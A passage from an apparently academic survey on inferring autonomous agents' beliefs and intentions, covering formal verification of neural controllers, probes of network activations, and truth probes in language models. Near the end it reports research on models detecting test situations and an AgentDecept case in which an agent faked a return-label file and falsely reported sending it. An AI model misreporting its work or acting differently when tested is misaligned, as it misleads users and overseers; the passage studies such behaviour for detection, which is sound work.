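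soid avoids all this, but an investigator who uses it needs some other way of checking what the log contains. The log shows the world as the car perceived it. If the sensors missed a van, the van is not among the inputs, and every proof about the program's response to those inputs is still correct. To establish a false belief, the investigator has to compare the log with a video, a witness or the wreckage.

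Cano Córdoba and colleagues relate the difference to a philosophical dispute over whether an agent's own reasoning is enough to explain its actions or an observer must add outside information. They place soid on the first side and their own method on the second.

### A careful car with a false map

The car at the junction might have been as careful as the standard one but had a map that wrongly marked the other car's lane as right-turn-only. It would then enter the junction regardless of the signal, because it would expect the other car to turn right. It would also drive on if it arrived first. The answers to the two questions would be (no, no), so an investigator who asked only those two would call the car reckless.

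The investigator can use soid to distinguish the two cars if the map entry is one of the program's inputs. The question to ask is whether the car might have waited had the lane been marked for traffic going straight on. The answer is yes for the careful car and no for the impatient one. A yes, together with the wrong entry in the log and a check of the real road markings, would be strong evidence that the car acted on a false belief.

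Judson and colleagues sketch a similar investigation but do not run it. A roadside system misclassifies a pedestrian hidden behind a truck as a cyclist and sends an approaching car a misleading warning. By the time the car's own sensors identify the pedestrian correctly, it is too late to stop. The false warning excuses the car only if it made a difference, so the investigator asks whether the car braked in response to it, and whether the car would have braked harder if the warning had been about a pedestrian. If both answers are yes, this suggests that the false information contributed to the crash. Two noes suggest that warnings had little effect on the car, so a correct one would not have helped.

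The intention quotient does worse. Suppose a careful car's map swaps road and pavement at the crosswalk. The car waits while a pedestrian stands on the pavement, because it places them in the road. It drives on when they step into the road, because it then places them on the pavement. A hostile car with a correct map would also wait until the pedestrian is in the road and then drive.

The two cars take the same action in every state of the model, so they have the same policy. Their three collision probabilities and their quotients are therefore equal in every state, and if the hostile car scores 0.86, the careful one does too. Generating more sequences cannot help tell the cars apart, because they would behave identically in those as well. A difference in belief can exactly offset a difference in goals, and changing the ice, the truck or the pedestrian does not correct the wrong map.

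Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the lack of knowledge about the agent's beliefs an intrinsic limitation of studying policies in this kind of model, and it is part of their reason for claiming only incomplete evidence of intent. Cano Córdoba later gives the example of a car whose sign reader misreads 30 as 80. The car accelerates to 80 km/h in 30 km/h zones, so the method may find evidence of intentional speeding even though the car is only trying to drive at the limit.

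The thesis defends the verdict by arguing that, for other road users, a car with this fault is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. That is a fair argument for taking both cars off the road, but a less convincing account of why they speed, because the cars behave differently once an investigator changes what the sign reader reports. If the sign reader reported 30, the faulty car would slow down and the deliberate speeder would not. The faulty car also needs a better sign reader, while the deliberate speeder needs a different policy.

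A new definition in the thesis has the same weakness. An agent is *committed* to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high while it believes that the outcome is still possible and not yet assured. The definition represents those beliefs with the highest and lowest probabilities from the investigator's model, which may not match what the agent believes. For example, a car with a false map may think that a collision is impossible when the model puts the highest probability at 0.9.

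The limitation may be less intrinsic than Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest. An investigator could add the map's contents to each state of the model and work out the car's policy for both the true and the false version. The careful car's quotient would then be high only with the false map, while the hostile car's would be high with the true map. The investigator would need to keep the two results separate, because the existing method averages over all sequences and would combine them.

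With either soid or the intention quotient, an investigator first has to suspect that the map is wrong. soid only answers the questions an investigator poses, and neither of the two published questions would have revealed the wrong lane marking. The investigator also needs the lane marking to be an input they can change. If a programmer had written it into the code as a constant, the investigator would have to edit the program. In a neural network, what the car learned about lanes may be spread over thousands of weights, with no single entry to correct. soid does not yet support deep neural networks, and an investigator would have to translate one into a policy for the relevant states before applying the intention quotient.

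## Verifying controllers that contain neural networks

From 2018, researchers at Imperial College London developed a way to check controllers that consist of a neural network, which soid cannot yet do for deep networks. Their main example is VerticalCAS, a prototype that warns pilots about approaching aircraft. Once a second it issues one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) describes the nine networks behind it, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network receives the other aircraft's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft lose their horizontal separation. It scores every advisory, and VerticalCAS issues the one with the highest score. With five hidden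 layers of 20 units, each network has only about 1,950 adjustable numbers.

### A network as a list of constraints

Each hidden unit calculates a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y, which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so linear constraints can describe it exactly with the help of a yes-or-no variable δ that selects the line. If x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are

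y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

When δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x, and the first then rules out a negative x. When δ is 0, the first and third force y to be 0, and the second then rules out a positive x. The weighted sums are already linear, so a whole network becomes a list of linear constraints with one δ per unit. Akintunde and colleagues pass this list to Gurobi, a commercial solver for such constraints.

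One VerticalCAS network has 100 switches, so it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible settings. The solver does not have to try them all. If the bounds show that a unit's input can never be negative, for example, its switch must be 1.

### Unrolling the loop

A single advisory is rarely dangerous, so the team checks the network together with the pilot and the aircraft. They give the solver one set of variables for the situation at the start, another for one second later, and so on. Constraints link each set to the next through the network's advisory, the pilot's response and the equations of motion. A last constraint requires the final situation to be unsafe. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. If none exists, the team has proved that the model cannot be in an unsafe situation at that second.

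In the experiment, an aircraft with VerticalCAS is descending while the other aircraft flies level 129 to 133 feet below it. They will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds, and a vertical gap of 100 feet or less counts as unsafe. The pilot may choose from a continuous range of accelerations, but the team allowed only three values. That gives 3ᵏ possible sequences of responses over k seconds, or 729 over six seconds. The tool checked each sequence as a separate problem, using eight parallel processes.

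| Seconds ahead | Descending at 19.5 ft/s | Descending at 28.5 ft/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe (0.6 s) | safe (0.7 s) |
| 2 | safe (2.9 s) | unsafe (1.4 s) |
| 3 | safe (10.7 s) | unsafe (1.8 s) |
| 4 | safe (39.6 s) | unsafe (2.6 s) |
| 5 | safe (146 s) | unsafe (3.8 s) |
| 6 | safe (797 s) | safe (569 s) |

Counterexamples are quick to find because the tool can stop at the first one, whereas a proof has to rule out every sequence. The time needed for a proof roughly quadruples with each additional second it covers. At that rate, checking the full 25 seconds would take about seven million years on the team's desktop computer.

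For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a run that is unsafe after three seconds. The network advises the pilot to climb every time, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. By the paper's equations, the gap shrinks from 129 feet to 110.5, then 100.1, then 97.7.

The network recommended a climb from the first second. If the pilot had been allowed to accelerate at up to a third of g, as the model allows after "do not descend", the same advice would have kept the aircraft at least 105 feet apart. The counterexample therefore shows that the advice does not guarantee separation for every permitted response, not that the network misjudged the situation. The formula also ignores that the aircraft were still 22 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so "unsafe" again covers more situations than the word suggests. The proofs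 do not cover accelerations between the three chosen values.

The limit on the number of steps is partly unavoidable. Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether it eventually reaches a given condition, even if the environment is completely predictable. Real numbers have unlimited digits, so two of them can store a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the reading head. Piecewise-linear functions can then carry out the machine's steps, so a general checker would have to solve the halting problem.

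Proofs about particular systems are still possible. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presents the first algorithm for proofs over unbounded time about agents whose networks have memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends such checks to several agents and to all formulas of linear temporal logic. Any proof these methods find is valid, but they cannot settle every case.

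### Networks with memory

The VerticalCAS networks carry nothing from one step to the next except the previous advisory. A *recurrent* network feeds the values of its hidden units back into itself at the next step, so its output can depend on every input it has received. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) handles this by unrolling the network as well. For a sequence of five inputs, it replaces the recurrent network with an ordinary one that contains five copies of the hidden units, each feeding the next. The two networks give the same output for every sequence of that length.

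The team trained a recurrent network with 16 hidden units to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right, and checked up to eight steps. They compared two ways of feeding inputs to the unrolled network. The first processes all the inputs in the first layer and carries the results forward, and the second passes each input along unchanged until the layer that needs it. At eight steps, the second version needed 4,970 variables instead of 11,130, which reduced the solving time for one property from 693 seconds to 0.7. The paper describes the second version as faster in all cases, but in its figures this is true only from four steps on.

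In one counterexample, the pendulum starts exactly upright and the network pushes it left three times in a row, although it is already falling left. The run doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the lean or detected it but had learned a bad response. An investigator could say much more if the system first described the world and then acted on that description.

### What a perception network lets an agent know

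In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues verify systems whose agents use a neural network to turn observations of the environment into a *percept*, and hand-written rules to choose an action. An agent's local state consists of its percept and some private data. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) extend the approach to any number of agents in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*.

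The logic in these systems describes what agents can bring about and has no K operator. But the model is an interpreted system like the one for Autosub6000, so the definition of K still applies. Two states of the world are indistinguishable to the agent if its private data are the same in both and its network produces the same percept. To test whether the agent knows that an obstacle is a person, a verifier can use the solver to search for a reachable state that is indistinguishable from the current one but in which the obstacle is not a person. If no such state exists, the agent knows that the obstacle is a person. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) uses a similar method for ordinary programs, where indistinguishability depends on which variables an agent can observe.

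Suppose a car's perception network receives an obstacle's height x in metres. It has one hidden unit, z = ReLU(x − 1), and outputs "person" if z is greater than 0.2 and "litter" otherwise. The car stops for "person" and drives over "litter". Only the four obstacles in the table can occur.

| Obstacle | Height x | Hidden unit z | Label | Known to be a person from x? | From z? | From the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
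| Standing person | 1.7 | 0.7 | "person" | yes | yes | yes |
| Stooping person | 1.1 | 0.1 | "litter" | yes | yes | no |
| Crouching person | 0.9 | 0 | "litter" | yes | no | no |
| Plastic bag | 0.4 | 0 | "litter" | no | no | no |

If the car hits the crouching person, its log contains the label "litter", which looks like a false stored belief. In the informational sense of knowledge, the input to the car's rules established only that the obstacle was not a standing person. It did not establish that the obstacle was litter, because the label actually means "no taller than 1.2 metres" and two kinds of people also receive it.

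The verdict depends on what the verifier treats as the agent's local state. If it is the height, the car knew about all three people. If it is the hidden unit, the car knew about two, and if it is the label, only one. Each layer in a network like this is calculated from the one before, so information lost at one layer cannot reappear later, and a verifier can locate where the loss occurred. Information about the crouching person was lost at the hidden unit. Information about the stooping person was lost only at the final threshold, which would be easier to repair.

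Such a check works best at the label. Further back, it soon counts too much as knowledge, because two different scenes rarely produce exactly the same activations. Suppose an echo sets a recurrent unit to 1, and the unit then halves its value at every step without new input. After 1,000 such steps, its value is about 10⁻³⁰¹. That still differs from 0, so the agent knows in the informational sense that there was an echo, although such a small number is unlikely to influence any decision.

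Bounded unrolling creates the opposite problem. A solver that searches only states reachable within five steps may miss one in which the label is wrong, and omitting states makes an agent look better informed than it is, as in the Autosub6000 study. Overestimating the reachable states is therefore safer for proving knowledge.

### What the labels leave out

The designer chooses the labels, so if the list doesn't include "child", no stored label can record that the car took something for a child, whatever its network has learned about children. Between the camera and the label, the network computes only numbers with no assigned meanings. K can be used to establish whether those numbers carry a piece of information, but not whether later layers use it. Attempts to decode such contents from the activations are a separate line of research.

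Many controllers have no label that describes the world. In the two-aircraft version of VerticalCAS, the percept is the advisory. A verifier could test whether a pilot who is told to climb thereby knows that the other aircraft is below, by searching for a state in which the network advises climbing and the other aircraft is above. This would establish what the advice reveals to the pilot, but not that the network had represented the other aircraft's position and reasoned from it.

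### Explicit beliefs about hidden states

Designers can instead give the agent a belief that they can read and verify. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford studies models in which a neural network supplies the percepts and the agent maintains a probability for each possible hidden state. After each percept, the agent discards the states for which the network would have produced a different percept, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

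In the litter example, suppose 97% of obstacles are bags, 2% are standing people, 0.5% are stooping people and 0.5% are crouching people. The label "litter" rules out a standing person, so the probability that the obstacle is a person becomes 1/98, or about 1%. Suppose also that half of all stooping and crouching people stand up before the next image. If the label is "litter" again, the probability falls to 0.5/97.5, or about 0.5%.

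The update accounts for the network's mistakes because it uses the states that actually produce each label, rather than the label's name. This lets a control rule slow the car at a 1% risk, which it could not do if it read only the label "litter". The risk would also be in the log, so an investigator could ask whether the agent ignored a risk it had recorded. But the figure's accuracy depends on the assumed frequencies, and it is correct only if the model covers every kind of obstacle the network labels "litter".

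On a real road, the hidden state includes continuous quantities such as position and speed, so the agent cannot list every possible state. A ReLU network helps because it divides its input space into flat-sided regions and gives every point in a region the same label. The group's algorithms use these regions to represent beliefs, but larger networks can have far more of them. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), also from this group, includes optimal strategies for the two-aircraft example over short horizons.

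If a model has hidden states and there is no deadline, no algorithm can decide in general whether some strategy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. This is true even if the model has finitely many states and no neural network. Practical methods therefore either set a deadline or give later outcomes less weight and calculate upper and lower limits on the best result. As with the submarine's probabilities, the undecidability matters much less to an investigator with a finished log.

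### How large a network can be checked

The aircraft examples are tiny but were already difficult to verify. In the two-aircraft version, each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. From one starting position, the tool took 994 seconds to determine whether a pilot had a strategy for being safe three seconds later. When the question was about four seconds later, every method exceeded the one-hour limit. Other starting positions were much easier, and for one of them the tool took less than ten seconds to check five seconds ahead.

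Verification tools have improved since 2020, especially for checking networks on their own, without an aircraft or a pilot. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools on 3,618 problems. A typical problem is to determine whether small changes to an image can change the network's classification. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on the value of every unit, layer by layer. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter limits for each. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

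The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. The competition has only 18 problems for this network, and a problem's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that these problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values slightly. A proof about one pixel in one photograph covers very little of the network's possible behavior.

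The competition's two vision transformers are a better comparison for language models, which are also transformers. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately made them narrow and only two or three layers deep, and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, and a tool has 100 seconds per problem.

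The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their language models, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The difficulty of verification probably grows by more than these ratios, since the work can grow exponentially with the number of units. A language-model agent also runs its network for every word or word fragment it writes, so verifying even a short episode would mean unrolling thousands of steps.

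Specialists still treat closed-loop verification as a separate and smaller field. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks for neural controllers connected to physical systems.

Rounding also limits the proofs. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. The earlier VNN-COMP rules allowed small violations of the constraints, so one tool could in principle prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026, but concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network.

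Faster tools would not be enough to apply these methods to a language model. "The vertical gap stays above 100 feet" is a linear constraint on one variable, but nobody knows how to express "does not upload harmful software while believing that the target is real" as an equivalent constraint on a language model's inputs and outputs.

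## Reading beliefs from a trained network's activations

A verifier checking a formula like "never uploads harmful software while believing that the target is real" needs something inside the network that can stand in for the belief. The usual tool for finding it is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. To build one for a self-driving car, researchers would record the activations in thousands of scenes, label each scene "van in the junction" or "no van", and search for weights that separate the two groups. Most probes are linear. Given a list of activations h and a list of weights w, a linear probe computes the weighted sum w·h and gives the probability of a van as 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)).

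A successful probe does not prove that the network has a belief about vans. A classifier trained on the camera's pixels might also find the van, and nobody would call the pixels a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for treating a representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise they could not help to explain its success.
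- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs fit together. If the model believes a statement, it disbelieves the negation, and rephrasing the statement makes no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same decoding method works across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

They devised the conditions for language models, but these suit other networks too. To meet the accuracy condition, a probe must usually be right on questions with known answers. Otherwise, there is little reason to trust it when it indicates that an agent believed something false, which is often what an investigator suspects.

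### Remembering a sign in a maze

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to find treasure in a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees whether the treasure is up or down from the junction at the end of a 50-step corridor, and it has to remember this until it gets there.

In such a maze, researchers can calculate the correct belief, the probability of every possible state given all observations so far. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information the network's hidden state contained about this belief. With 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, the maze has 102 states, so identifying one takes log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Networks with more of this information tended to earn more reward (a correlation of 0.82), and none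 with less than 5 bits played perfectly. When the team added random variables unrelated to the treasure, the hidden states lost information about them during training.

This is strong evidence of accuracy, but a total in bits can hide the loss of the one bit that matters. A network that tracked its position exactly but no longer encoded the treasure's location would still score 5.67 bits, and its choice at the junction would be no better than chance. If it turned the wrong way, an investigator would need to read that single bit. Lambrechts and colleagues also did not alter the hidden states to see whether behaviour changed, so their evidence that the network uses this information is only correlational.

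Designers can avoid some of this decoding by giving the network an explicit belief state. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a recurrent network whose policy takes as input an explicit estimate and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. An investigator would know where to look for the belief, but would still have to check that the two quantities in the trained network represent what their names suggest.

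### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) altered the activations of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 board. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had three recurrent layers and learned from 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game or built-in planning routine.

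The team guessed that an agent that plans would represent two things about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. These probes did far better than probes that received the board instead of the activations. The combined readings for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

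They then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. Without edits, it took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

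| Layer edited | Walking: probe's weights | Walking: random weights | Pushing: probe's weights | Pushing: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random weights varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for walking in layer 3, so some random edits must have worked quite often. The probe's weights still did much better on average, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probe reads. Under the test for idle beliefs, the entry is not idle, because changing it changes what the agent does.

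The probes decode something closer to an intention than to a belief about the world. If the agent pushed a box into a corner and ruined the puzzle, an investigator could check whether the decoded plan had included that push, but not whether the agent had recognised that it would ruin the puzzle. It is also less certain what the edited activations represent than the success rates suggest. The squares labelled "never" include every wall, so the edit may have made the agent treat the short route as blocked, rather than as a route it did not plan to take. The agent would go the long way in either case, but it would have a false belief only if it treated the short route as blocked.

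### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about a whole class of agents. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from any other state, and with transition probabilities that never change. The agent accepts goals consisting of up to n steps. It chooses its actions without randomness, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

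|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely a van in the junction is to leave within a second if the car waits. The investigator gives the car a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can flash its lights and then wait beside a van 100 times, with the van leaving at most k times, or it can sound its horn and do the same, with the van leaving more than k times. The car's first action shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.2, a perfect agent sounds its horn for small values of k and switches to its lights when k reaches 20. The investigator then divides 20 by 100 to get the estimate.

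A goal with 100 repetitions has 201 steps. If δ is 0.1, the error for P = 0.2 is at most 0.04. For a danger with a probability of one in a thousand, the error is at most 0.0033, which is more than three times the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the agent treats that danger as impossible. This is a problem because rare dangers are often the ones investigators care about.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, all the agents that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. The long goals are essential, however,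 because if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

The theorem does not establish what an agent believed when it made a particular decision. The recovered model includes the chance that a van will leave, but not whether the car believed a van was there when it drove in. Richens and colleagues also note that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows. Cifuentes adds that the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so the agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it had.

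A variant of the theorem would be more useful after an accident. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its *own* model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. For the careful car with the false map, the recovered model should show the other car as nearly certain to turn right. But the investigator would have to give the car long, unusual goals, which ordinary driving software would not accept.

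### Truth probes in language models

Researchers studying language models have mostly tested whether a model represents a sentence as true, which is more general than a belief about vans. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on the activations that sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" produce. The classifiers were accurate on the sentences Azaria and Mitchell had collected, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark suspected that such classifiers had found features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

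Another early method relied on coherence alone and looked for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many other properties behave this way too, such as being believed by most Westerners.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined layer by layer the trouble that negation causes for probes. They measured performance by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one. In a model with 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences without "not" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On sentences with "not", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. From the middle layers on, it scored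 well on both kinds of sentence.

A simplified calculation shows how a probe can be so consistently wrong. Suppose one component of the activations, of size b, is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. A second component, of size a, has the same signs for ordinary sentences but the opposite signs for negated ones. If the training data contains no negated sentences, the two components always agree, so the probe weights each in proportion to its size. A true ordinary sentence then scores a² + b², but a true negated sentence scores b² − a². Poulis and colleagues' estimates put a² and b² at about 0.38 and 0.10 in layer 7, so the probe classifies true negated sentences as false. In layer 12 both are about 0.33, so the score is about zero. An investigator who applied an early-layer probe to "the target is not real" could conclude the opposite of what the network represents.

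Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that take several steps to verify, such as sums or counts of cities. They conclude that truth probes are reliable mainly for factual recall. This seriously limits their use in judging an agent, because its most important beliefs are usually conclusions it has drawn from its situation.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a 70-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But their AUROC was only about 0.55, close to chance, when the model had changed its answer to match a user's opinion or when the prompt had told it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all these kinds together worked well on all of them. The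 model therefore has a general truth direction, but researchers need examples of each kind of falsehood to find it, and their probe could still miss a new kind.

To test whether a smaller model uses the truth directions they had found, the researchers shifted its activations along them. Shifts along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while a shift along the general truth direction lowered them by about 7%. The general direction is the best one for monitoring, but the model apparently does not rely on it.

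| Experiment | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts and colleagues, maze | about 6.5 of 6.67 bits | not tested | weaker when the agent acts more randomly | correlation with reward |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | far above baseline | routes mostly connected | one probe works for every square | edits succeed in 56% to 99% of levels |
| Poulis and colleagues, truth of sentences | almost perfect for simple facts | reversed for negations in early layers | poor between easy and hard tasks | not tested |
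| Ying and colleagues, truth of sentences | AUROC above 0.95 within each kind | not tested directly | good, except for kinds of lie missing from training | small effects |

The Sokoban experiment has by far the best evidence that an agent uses the representations read from its activations, but that agent sees the whole board, so there are no hidden facts for it to be wrong about. The truth probes concern facts about the world, but nobody has shown that the general direction they find has much influence on what the model does.

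### Probes for an agent's situation

Researchers also use probes to study what a language model represents about its own circumstances. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could detect test situations in at least some layers of every model examined. The researchers built the probe from simple pairs of contrasting prompts, and it also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks. The models' outputs expressed this awareness only partly, and editing the activations gave some control over it. These results meet the criteria of accuracy, uniformity and use fairly well. But test prompts tend to have a recognisable style, and a probe could be detecting that style rather than the model's conclusion that it is being tested.

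*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies guards, which are models that check whether an agent's actions are safe. It compares pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action. In one record of each pair, the description of the tool the agent used lacked some information, which made using the tool unsafe. A reading of the guards' activations ranked the unsafe record higher with an accuracy of up to 0.94, and up to 0.98 in general-purpose models. The guards' own verdicts separated the records less well. When the altered description belonged to a tool the agent had not used, the reading was close to chance, so it was not just responding to missing text. These results resemble the explanation of unused data. The information had reached the activations but had only a weak effect on the verdict, so it does not fully meet the criterion of use.

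Behaviour provides better evidence of coherence than these probes do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, a game in which players hide their roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts asking for probabilities, decisions or bets, and tested whether a single degree of belief could account for all the answers. For the most capable models, the degree of belief inferred from some answers ranked the cases correctly on the other answers about 80% to 95% of the time. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise found that larger models pass consistency checks more often.

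This supports ascribing functional beliefs to such models, but Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably while it reasons. An investigator who questions the model after an accident may therefore measure a different belief from the one it acted on. Rerunning the model from the logged moment would help the investigator measure the earlier belief.

### Why a probe cannot simply replace the belief operator

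In AJPF, "the car believes safe" is true exactly when the program's own rules would treat "safe" as true. For a trained network, a verifier could replace this with "the probe's output is above 0.5". This is technically possible for a small network, because a linear probe adds only one more linear constraint. A solver like the one used for VerticalCAS could try to prove that the network never advises a descent while the probe's output indicates "aircraft below". But if the probe actually detected something that usually accompanies an aircraft below, the proof would be about that instead of the network's belief.

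A probe also makes fewer distinctions than AJPF's operator, which separates disbelief from the absence of belief. A probe trained on true and false examples scores every set of activations, even when the network encodes nothing about the matter. A score of 0.5 could mean that the agent is undecided or that the question never arose. To tell these apart, researchers would also need to train the probe on examples of ignorance.

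The probe also makes errors. Suppose an agent is aware of a serious risk in 1% of its decisions. A probe detects this awareness in 95% of the cases where it is present (its sensitivity) and correctly indicates its absence in 95% of the others (its specificity). Among 10,000 decisions, 100 involve awareness, and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the remaining 9,900, which is 495. A positive reading is therefore right in 95 of 590 cases, or about 16%.

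This figure depends heavily on the starting rate. If other evidence had already put the probability of awareness at 50%, the same reading would be right 95% of the time. An investigator therefore has to estimate how common awareness is in comparable decisions, which cannot be determined from the activations alone. A second reading may not help much. If the errors were independent, two positive readings would raise the 16% to 78%. But a probe that is wrong about one set of activations will probably be wrong about similar ones, and will certainly be wrong again about the same ones.

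A stricter threshold can make a probe's positive readings less trustworthy. Suppose another probe detects 60% of the cases of awareness at a threshold that allows 2% false positives, but only 20% at a threshold that allows 1%. If awareness is again present in 1% of decisions, a positive reading is right 23% of the time at the looser threshold and 17% at the stricter one, because the stricter threshold removes two-thirds of the true detections but only half of the false alarms.

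*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) acknowledges that lie detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives, and that AUROC does not measure whether a detector meets them. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) makes the related point that an internal warning signal is not a probability of failure and must be calibrated to the situation in which the agent acts.

A probe may also read a different network from the one that acted. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks under pressure, such as returning a purchase, and compared what they told the user with what they had done. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own file under the same name and reported that it had sent the label. To train probes for such deception, the team replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash,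 an open-weight model, and read that model's activations rather than those of the original agents. A high score is therefore evidence that the transcript contains signs of deception, but not that the agent represented its own report as false.

### What editing the activations adds

Editing a network's activations can establish that its output depends on the information a probe reads, which the probe's readings alone cannot do, however accurate they are. Suppose a car has driven into a junction and hit a van, and a probe indicates that the car's network represented the van. The investigator could restore the logged state, remove that representation and run the network again to see whether its output changes. They would then repeat the edit in other situations.

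| Does removing the representation change the action? | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Yes, at the logged moment | The decision to drive in depended on representing the van |
| Not then, but in other situations | The network can act on the representation, so the car may have disregarded the risk |
| In no situation tested | The representation is idle, like a danger entry that no rule reads |

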